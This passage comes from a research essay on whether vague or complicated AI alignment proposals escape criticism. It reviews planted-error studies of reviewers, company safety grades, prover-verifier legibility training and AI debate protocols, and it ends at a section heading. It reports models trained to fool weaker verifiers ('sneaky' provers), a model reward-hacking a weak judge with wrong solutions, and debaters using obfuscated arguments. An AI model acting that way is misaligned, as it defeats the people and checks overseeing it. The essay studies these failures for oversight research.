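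A commenter who had lectured on agent foundations in Tokyo made a more specific criticism. They pointed out that the field's mathematics is supposed to apply to any agent, and asked why researchers had done so little to test it on existing language models, for example by checking whether ChatGPT internally follows a particular decision theory. The commenter had considered making this a separate post but was intimidated by how the people they were criticising might react. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that respected authors may sometimes escape criticism because critics are nervous, even when those critics have read the work and have a definite objection.

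### Plans whose authors have power

The argument that obscure proposals get ignored is weakest for AI companies' plans. Many people read these plans because of who wrote them, and a company can carry out its plan without convincing any critic. For instance, Jan Leike's plan for OpenAI to build AI assistants for alignment research drew a long critique on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The critic's main worry was that such assistants would also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Leike had answered that AI would probably automate machine learning research anyway, so building the assistants might not change the overall pace. The critic couldn't see why this made the plan safe and had to guess at the missing premise. Perhaps Leike thought that making AI safe would take little extra effort, or that OpenAI would have a large enough lead to wait. The critic also asked how OpenAI would recognise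 that its methods had failed, since a deceptive system could appear aligned. The critic praised Leike for being open about several other weaknesses. But because of the plan's gaps on these two points, the critic couldn't give a counterexample and mostly asked for more detail.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI and the company's related research. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five answered.

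| Company | Answered the survey | Existential safety grade | Overall score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

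Saying little didn't protect a company's grades. Companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83 overall, and those that didn't averaged 0.58. Companies with good practices have more reason to describe them, so this gap doesn't prove that silence lowered the scores. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their scores are almost identical. The Future of Life Institute itself acknowledges that it is hard to tell a poor strategy from a poorly disclosed one.

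Disclosure did expose companies to specific criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing related to its internal use of new models, and it admitted that some testing had finished only after staff were using a model widely. The reviewers criticised this, and the institute gave OpenAI advice it could act on, which was to assess the risks of internal use first. OpenAI still came top for risk assessment. Reviewers could accuse Anthropic of retreating from its promise to pause development because the original promise was definite enough to compare with the new one. Anthropic still had the best grade for its safety framework, a B−, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had published no framework, got an F.

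The reviewers disagreed more about what to infer from silence on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A lack of reported retaliation, like a lack of counterexamples to a proposal, could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody found out. All three companies failed the whistleblowing part of the index.

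It is much less clear that missing detail harmed the companies beyond lowering their grades. The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing the comparison will put reputational pressure on them, and the press does cover the results. Kulp (2025) reported that companies got Ds and Fs for existential safety in the previous edition, published in December 2025. Seven months later the best grade was a D+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the new results. Anthropic did suffer a serious setback in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, but the order cited national security, not a gap in the company's alignment plan.

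### What an author learns from a refutation

The neglect argument also assumes that authors benefit from having their proposals broken, as Alex Turner did early in his work. He proposed whitelisting, in which developers give an AI a list of permitted changes to its surroundings and penalise it for any others. Abram Demski commented that the most damning problem seemed to be "clinginess", meaning that the AI might also try to stop other people from making changes. Turner expected to need a summer to solve this, but he found a solution on a flight after about five hours of running through scenarios. It became his second prize-winning entry to the AI Alignment Prize. Demski could point out the problem only because whitelisting was definite enough for him to see what the AI would do.

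Christiano defended this way of working in a reply to Nate Soares. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares argued that most research plans ignore the main difficulty. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Christiano replied that the productive course is to find the hardest problems researchers can describe concretely and try to solve them, while accepting that others will turn up.

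He gave four examples of how an AI might gain abilities in ways that could challenge his plan, such as searching internally for strategies that work or designing new algorithms that bring their own risks. He saw real problems in some of these cases but nothing fatal, and asked Soares for a worse example. He suspected that Soares's argument had "fatal holes in it which are hidden by its vagueness". He also admitted that Soares could reasonably find ARC's hopes for solving ELK too vague to engage with.

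John Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hardest part. He argued that if plan after plan seems to fail for a similar reason, researchers have evidence of an underlying difficulty before they can define it, and those who ignore that evidence will waste time on hopeless plans. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples people could discuss, not formal statements. He thought anyone who had found a real pattern should be able to show it in a particular case.

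Wentworth's objection does identify a limit on what an author can learn from refutation. Critics help improve the parts of a proposal that they can analyse, but the main difficulty may be in other parts. Christiano expected his opponents to say that he was concrete only about parts that didn't matter, while "systematically pushing all the difficulty into the parts I'm still vague about". If they were right, he could answer many counterexamples without getting much closer to a solution.

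Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, is more optimistic about flawed proposals. He wouldn't bet on any existing one, but thinks the field is making progress because research usually advances by correcting unpromising ideas. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's earth-centred system. Chemists worked out basic molecular formulas by combining several approaches, each only partly right.

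One reader replied that a lot of garbage must have looked like garbage at the time too. The history of science mostly preserves the mistakes that led to progress, so we can't use it to judge how often a bad idea turns into a good one. The theory in Shimi's astronomical example was also clear enough to compare with observations, so astronomers could see where its predictions were wrong and change it. An author has much less to work with when nobody can locate the mistake.

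### When neglect cancels the advantage

In the earlier example of 100 clear and 100 obscure proposals, 95 in each group are flawed. If critics read every clear proposal but only 20 of the obscure ones, about 14.5 clear proposals survive at the earlier detection rates. In the obscure group, critics break only 1.9 proposals on average, which leaves 18.1 that they read but didn't break and 80 that they didn't read.

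If funders trust every proposal that nobody has broken, neglect increases the advantage of obscurity, because 98.1 obscure proposals qualify, compared with 90.5 if critics read them all. If funders trust only proposals that critics have read and failed to break, 18.1 obscure proposals qualify, only a few more than the 14.5 clear ones. Funders could also require critics to confirm that they understood the proposal. If critics understood only half the obscure proposals they read, about nine would qualify, fewer than the clear ones.

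The advantage of obscurity therefore disappears when a proposal needs someone's informed approval before anything happens. Unknown authors who want a prize, a grant or readers on a forum are usually in this position. The drawback is that four of the five sound obscure proposals in the example go unread, and their authors miss criticism that could help them fix their proposals.

Established researchers depend less on such approval because they already have readers and perhaps funding, and some critics may hesitate to challenge them. Companies depend on it least. The index's reviewers gave low grades to plans that lacked detail, but a company with the money and computing power to build an advanced AI can do so without a passing grade.

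## Do reviewers miss more flaws in complicated or obscure work?

In the example of 100 clear and 100 obscure proposals, critics find 90% of the flaws in the clear ones and 10% of those in the obscure ones. Both figures are invented, but researchers have planted errors in ordinary scientific papers and measured what share of them reviewers caught.

### What human reviewers find

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found on average about three of the nine major errors.

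*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two other trials in which reviewers did about as well. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the other, 203 reviewers caught roughly a third of the ten major errors, and 68% failed to see that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. Short training courses improved the *BMJ* reviewers' performance only modestly.

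A single reviewer in these trials therefore detected roughly 25–33% of the flaws. If critics of clear alignment proposals did no better than 30%, and 95% of the proposals were flawed, a proposal that survived one critic would have a 7% chance of being sound, compared with 34% at the assumed detection rate of 90%. But journal reviewers usually fit the work around their jobs and have to comment on the whole paper, while a breaker is trying to refute one proposal and may have studied the problem for months. So 30% is probably too low for a determined critic of a clear proposal.

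### Which errors AI reviewers miss

Similar tests of AI reviewers give widely varying results. *FLAWS* (2025) is a benchmark of 713 planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims. The best model, GPT-5, identified 39% of them when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test with one planted error in each of 115 papers. The best system mentioned only 27% of the errors. Some of the others appeared in its working notes but not in its final review.

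Later models did better. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best system, which used GPT-5.5, found 72% of the errors in the main comparison. Companies have released stronger models since, so the kinds of error reviewers miss are more informative than the overall percentage they find.

In Nguyen's results, small, precise errors were harder to find than faulty reasoning, which is nearly the reverse of what one might expect. The best system found 85% of the flaws in experiments, 83% of the false claims and 70% of the faulty reasoning, but only 47% of small mathematical changes such as a reversed sign. Reviewers can miss an error even in a precise, easily checked statement if they don't check it.

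However, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found much higher detection rates for mathematical errors. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and tested twelve AI reviewers. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 76% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning before answering, which may explain part of the difference. Nguyen's team also checked 40 of their own planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be definite. Most of the doubtful ones were among the numerical changes and empirical claims.

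Zubeldia and colleagues also planted false statements about what other papers had found. These were hard to catch in astrophysics, probably because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to notice them. The one system required to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of these errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded the papers but never did. Requiring a system to read the cited papers gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already.

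This is some of the most relevant evidence on complicated proposals, whose flaws also take a lot of work to check. Reviewers may skip laborious checks even when they have the means to do them. The instructions also made a large difference. Claude Code found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when the researchers asked it only to write a referee report, and 61% when they gave the same model and tools detailed instructions on what to check. It wrote 21 programs to test claims in the papers with the detailed instructions, and none without them.

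Almost every system in Zubeldia's test found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. This doesn't show whether critics find the most dangerous flaws in alignment proposals more easily, because the test's severity scale combined seriousness with obviousness. For example, a typo counted as subtle, and a contradiction between a paper's abstract and its body counted as blatant.

The reviewers' objections to mathematics were also the least reliable. On papers with no planted errors, automated checks and AI judges rejected 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of general objections. Technical material may therefore lead critics to reject more sound proposals as well as miss more flaws.

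None of these studies planted the same error in a simple paper and a complicated one, so they can't show how much complexity lowers the detection rate. Zubeldia and colleagues also excluded papers longer than 20 pages. Nguyen's results suggest that keeping track of a long argument is part of the difficulty. The best system in that study read each paper one passage at a time and kept a running summary of definitions and claims. It detected 83% of false claims, compared with 67% when GPT-5.5 was given the whole paper at once, but was hardly better at detecting small mathematical errors. However, it also made more comments, which gave it more chances to be right.

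### Information that isn't there

A vague proposal is hard to refute because of what it leaves out, so studies of missing information are especially relevant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the AI reviewers, so Litvak had to make the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the explanation of how a study had calculated its main measure.

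The best system found 71 of the final 100 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about whether it reported every measure. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only those that worked.

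If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, fewer than 1 in 6,000 errors would have got past all of them. In fact, 7 in 100 did. Some errors were evidently much harder than others for every system to find, which supports the earlier worry that adding reviewers with similar training may not help much. Running the same model three times found nothing new, but combining different models helped a lot.

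The sample is small, and Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so we can't compare the detection rates for omissions and mistakes. Human reviewers seem to have the same weakness, though. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised medical trials.

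Pointing out every omission would not be a good solution. Nguyen and colleagues put one AI reviewer online and examined the 283 comments that users had voted down. An AI judge classified 43 of them as demands for detail that the paper could reasonably leave out. Critics of a vague proposal have to work out which missing details could change the verdict, and they may annoy the author by asking for others.

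A reviewer who notices an important omission hasn't necessarily found a counterexample. Litvak would count the missing preregistration statement as a detected error if a reviewer asked about it, but in the builder-and-breaker game the same question would only be a request to finish the proposal. So even if critics caught every omission, that wouldn't show they could break vague proposals.

### Correct solutions that people struggle to check

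An experiment at OpenAI provides more direct evidence that how a solution is written affects whether people can judge it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to solve primary-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They then gave human contractors solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct.

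The model got better at the problems, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where checking is most useful.

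The model's training rewarded something other than clarity, and clarity declined as a side effect. Alignment proposals could become less clear in a similar way if authors keep revising them to meet objections and nobody rewards clarity.

The 45-second limit makes the result harder to interpret. People can read a smaller share of a long solution in that time, so they might have done much better with ten minutes. But critics of alignment proposals also have limited time, and complicated proposals take longer to review.

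Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model to write solutions that were easier to check. A second, much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether solutions were correct. The researchers rewarded the larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture of solutions that included the latest ones, so that it would learn to recognise the latest incorrect ones.

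The researchers aimed for two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. In the earlier model, perfect soundness is a detection rate of 100%, even when the author is trying to hide the flaw. The researchers could only approximate perfect soundness because they couldn't test every possible prover.

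By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as solutions from before training, and the model solved many more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions became harder for the contractors to judge in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with a flawed design.

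The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict and exploit the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

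The least legible model in this experiment was also the most accurate, but it became accurate because the researchers had an answer key and rewarded correct answers. Alignment researchers have no answer key for systems that don't exist yet. If they select proposals that nobody has refuted, they may end up with less legible proposals that are no more accurate.

### Admiring what one cannot follow

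A reviewer who can't follow a proposal may find no flaw in it and still refuse to recommend it. So obscurity helps an author most if reviewers miss the flaw and also take their confusion as a sign that the proposal is deep.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether people rate an abstract more highly when it includes irrelevant math. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The equation made no sense there, but participants rated the abstract that contained it 4.7 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

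The effect varied with what people had studied. The equation added 6.6 points among the 84 participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other fields such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the abstract with the equation scored 1.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experience reading research didn't seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong in people who had read more than 100 research reports as in those who had read 10 to 100.

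The average effect was small compared with the variation between participants, whose individual differences had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson also didn't add a meaningless sentence without mathematics to the other abstract, so we can't be sure the equation itself was responsible. He notes that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields, but he cites a similar result by Weisberg and colleagues, who found that irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

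Most alignment researchers have technical backgrounds, so a meaningless equation probably wouldn't impress them. Funders, officials and technical readers outside their own speciality may be more easily impressed. A computer scientist might quickly spot a bad algorithm but give too much credit to an unfamiliar philosophical argument.

Difficult prose might have a similar effect. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) found that management journals with more prestige among academics tended to be harder to read (a correlation of about 0.7 across ten journals). Prestigious journals may cover harder subjects, so Armstrong also rewrote passages from four papers to make them easier or harder to read without changing their content. He then asked 32 management academics, most of whom had refereed papers, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

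Armstrong's academics rated the easy versions about 3.3 on average and the originals about 4.1, but one passage accounted for much of the difference. Making ordinary academic prose harder did not raise its ratings. Armstrong wrote harder versions of two passages, and both scored slightly lower than the originals.

In *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals* (1989), Armstrong suggested that writing may have to be difficult enough to look scientific, but that further difficulty brings no benefit. He was replying to Hartley, Trueman and Meadows, who had found only weak evidence that difficult writing brings prestige. He also cited a study in which MBA students rated harder passages as more competent, so students may be easier to impress than academics.

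Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needless complexity made readers judge authors less favourably. Of 110 Stanford students he polled, 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then replaced words in graduate application essays with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus, and asked 71 students to rate, from −7 to 7, whether they would admit the applicant. The original essays averaged 0.67 and the most complicated versions −2.1.

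The substitutions might have made the essays clumsy as well as complicated, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse. He took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and swapped in shorter ones. Students who read the simpler version rated its author's intelligence 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the original.

In another experiment, 39 students read either a simple or a complicated translation of a paragraph by Descartes. Some knew who had written it, and others thought the author was anonymous. The simple translation raised the author's rating by 0.9 points among students who knew the author was Descartes and by 0.7 among those who didn't. Knowing it was Descartes raised the rating by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much, so his reputation more than offset the effect of a complicated translation. This fits the earlier observation that readers are more patient with well-known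 alignment researchers.

Armstrong's and Oppenheimer's results conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong's easy passages were simpler than anything in the journals he studied, but students rated even Oppenheimer's simplified dissertation 4.9 out of 7 for difficulty, so it may have been hard enough to look scientific. Above that level, extra difficulty brought no benefit in Armstrong's study and did harm in Oppenheimer's.

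Readers' reactions may also depend on what they blame for the difficulty. Oppenheimer gave 27 students an essay printed either normally or by a printer low on toner. Those with the faint copy rated the author more intelligent (5.0 compared with 4.0), apparently because they overcorrected for a problem that wasn't the author's fault. Eriksson's participants may similarly have blamed the subject, or their own lack of mathematics, when they couldn't understand the equation. An author may therefore lose credit for needlessly long words but gain some for a formalism that readers assume is necessary. This is only a guess, because none of these studies compared the two directly.

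None of these participants had to look for errors. Even if an equation makes a paper more impressive, a reader looking for a counterexample might examine the equation and find that it makes no sense.

### An experiment on alignment proposals

The studies of planted errors and of admiration each cover only part of how people choose between alignment proposals. A planted error usually has a definite correction, and most of the paper around it is sound. But a flaw in an alignment proposal may be an assumption that fails only in future systems, and experts may disagree about whether it is a flaw. However, alignment critics can often question the author, which most reviewers in these experiments could not.

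None of the experiments above used alignment proposals. An experiment that did could start with the proposals and counterexamples from the ELK contest. Researchers would write three versions of each proposal: a clear one, a complicated one with extra parts that don't affect the flaw, and a vague one that leaves important choices open. The vague version should fail whichever options are chosen, because otherwise a reviewer who found no flaw might have imagined a version that didn't have one.

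Each reviewer would see one randomly chosen version of each proposal and would need to be unfamiliar with the published counterexamples. The researchers would first ask for a counterexample, then separately ask how much funding the proposal deserved. Comparing the answers would show whether obscurity hides flaws, impresses reviewers, or does both. Reviewers would also predict what the proposal would do in a simple case, to test whether they had understood it. Some proposals should include a repair that defeats the known counterexample, so that the researchers could also count mistaken refutations.

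If the true detection rates were 90% and 10%, about five reviewers per version would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Distinguishing 60% from 30% would take about 40 per version, and distinguishing 30% from 20% would take about 290. Alignment is a small field, so researchers might be able to detect only a large effect unless each reviewer assessed several proposals. They would also be measuring how often reviewers find known flaws, which may be easier to find than flaws everyone has missed.

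## Can an honest critic answer an argument too complicated to check?

Research on AI debate is the closest formal study of how complexity can defeat criticism. In these debates, two AI systems argue before a judge who is less capable than either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. The debaters take turns making short statements, a person decides which of them said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

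In one example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument. But if each debater always raises the best objection available, the judge can infer that the other lines of argument wouldn't have changed the result.

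A debate can also test a claim that is too big to check directly. Suppose one AI gives a false total for the number of primes below a million. When it splits the range in half, its total for at least one half must also be false. Its opponent points out the false half, the first AI splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. But the opponent has to know in every round which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle a very large class of problems, but their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always know where the error is.

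### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happened when people debated physics problems under these rules. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them.

In early debates, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the organisers would save a copy of the debater at the moment it made the statement, and the opponent could question that copy later. The copy would have no record of which part of the argument the opponent later attacked, so its answers would either commit the debater to the details or expose an inconsistency.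 Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this an obfuscated argument, and they found no remedy for it.

They show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim, F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Logicians count an if–then statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but which one depends on A. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, with a new unsettled statement each time. The number of assertions doubles with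 every round and only one of them is false, so after ten rounds the false assertion is one of 1,024.

The physics debaters did something similar in ordinary language. They picked a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer was right, had about an even chance of being true otherwise, and sounded like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. But nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so we don't know how often the flaws were too hard to find.

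### A thousand steps, one of them false

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. One step is false, but each looks plausible on its own. A critic who can challenge one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one, and would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance.

A judge learns very little by checking a modest number of steps. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, and 100 randomly chosen steps pass, the judge should still put the chance of a flaw at 47%. Checking 100 steps gives a detection rate of 10%, the same rate assumed for obscure proposals in the earlier model.

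The critic may still have excellent reasons to think that the conclusion is false. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048, a very large number, is a product of smaller ones, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors, on the grounds that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false. But a debater who could reliably tell which one, for any X, could use this ability to factor the number.

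If the judge accepted any argument unless the critic could locate the flaw, the 1,000-step argument would succeed 999 times out of 1,000 against a critic with one challenge. Debaters could then defend almost any false claim by making the argument long enough.

The opposite rule is to reject an argument whenever the critic insists that it has a flaw somewhere. A dishonest critic could then defeat any long argument, even a sound one, by making the same claim as an honest critic. Honest arguments in the physics debates were often long too. Two had about 30 points each when less than half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point to side with the honest debater. If both sides need long arguments, the judge rejects both and doesn't learn which side is right.

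The judge could instead ask whether the critic should have been able to find a flaw if there was one. This might work for RSA-2048, because checking the proof that a quick test is reliable is much easier than finding the factors. If the critic finds no flaw in that proof, that is good evidence that it has none. In physics, though, an expert may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have gone wrong before, and that experience is hard to convey to a layperson.

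### Prover–estimator debate

One possible solution is to make the debaters write out their arguments in full. Under the rules in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation, but must supply the complete argument in a form that people could judge. An AI defending a large change to a program, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this can be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning is short, because the version that people can follow may be enormously longer.

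*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job instead. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, not find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

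The prover gains an amount proportional to the estimator's error if it bets in the right direction, and loses otherwise. Nobody knows the truth in the middle rounds, so the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. Human judgement is used only in the last round. The rewards grow each round, so an estimator that lies early loses more later than it gained.

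In the 1,000-step example, the prover might split the argument into ten groups of 100 steps. The estimator can give the conclusion a 0% chance of being true and each group a 90% chance of being sound. These estimates are consistent because the false step is certain to be in one of the groups but could equally be in any of them. When the prover splits one group into ten smaller ones, the estimator gives each of those 99%, and in the last round it gives each single step 99.9%. If the prover has no better idea where the flaw is and bets that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages out at zero. So the critic can admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is without losing.

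Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover in this game that knows the answers to its own subclaims can get a positive reward whatever the estimator does, provided that its argument is "stable". They also proved that, for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can prevent it from gaining by lying. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so the prover has to split its claim into only a few at a time.

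The second result holds on average over many questions, so some of the prover's lies may still go undetected. It also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, it is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, even if the errors occur in the worst possible combination.

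Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support the drug. The claim fails only if at least 100 of the 400, or a quarter, are wrong. The chance of this is at most four times the chance that any particular study is wrong, so *ρ* is 4. For the 1,000-step argument *ρ* is 1,000, since each step can have only a 0.1% chance of being false while the conclusion is certain to be false.

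Prover–estimator debate therefore doesn't help with a sound argument that depends on 1,000 separate steps. A dishonest estimator can assign each true step a probability of 99.9%, and the honest prover gains almost nothing by correcting an error that small. The protocol therefore rejects such arguments whether or not they are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that fails if any one of a long series of imprecise judgements is wrong. For mathematical steps, which are precise, they suggest using proofs that a computer can check.

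How limiting this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that a judge could trust an argument whose conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws, but they believed that many important decisions can't be justified this way. Nobody has yet measured how often they can.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error and corrected the definition. They could do this because the theorem was stated precisely, which is a small example of the benefit of clarity.

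*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced the bets with a simpler rule. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with the odds weighted by the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the claim about the drug is false, at least a quarter of the 400 supporting studies must be wrong, so a random pick finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. If the prover relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and the critic wins by pointing this out.

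The critic needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Honesty is also the best policy on every question, not just on average. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 150 debates give a 90% chance of catching it. If each claim rested on 99 papers or other subclaims, checking everything three levels down would take about 970,000 judgements.

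Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do substantially better if the only way to learn what the human judge thinks about a step is to ask. For the 1,000-step argument, their bound implies that being right at least 90% of the time requires asking about at least 800 steps. The proof doesn't cover a critic who can guess from experience where an argument is likely to fail, as the organisers of the ELK contest often could after months of work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without the opponent, but one of its two methods also requires the result to hold even if a small share of the answers are wrong, and the other relies on algebraic structure that human judgement is unlikely to have.

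### Experiments with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models to play prover–estimator debate about long reading passages. The training largely failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

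Guan and Hou conclude that rules which reward honesty in theory may not make models honest in practice. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. That seems too strong, because their largest model had only 8 billion parameters and they list model size among the limitations. They also kept the debates short and never tested obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the method is hard to get working, but provides little evidence about whether it would defeat obfuscation.

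A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and reached 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two.

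This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right, so a critic can evidently overwhelm a judge just as an author can. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a summary also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with the limit the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They worry that the limit might also keep out some substantive criticism.

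Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate improved on one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier study of one-sided advice in which human advisers caused many of the judge's mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

### What carries over to human review

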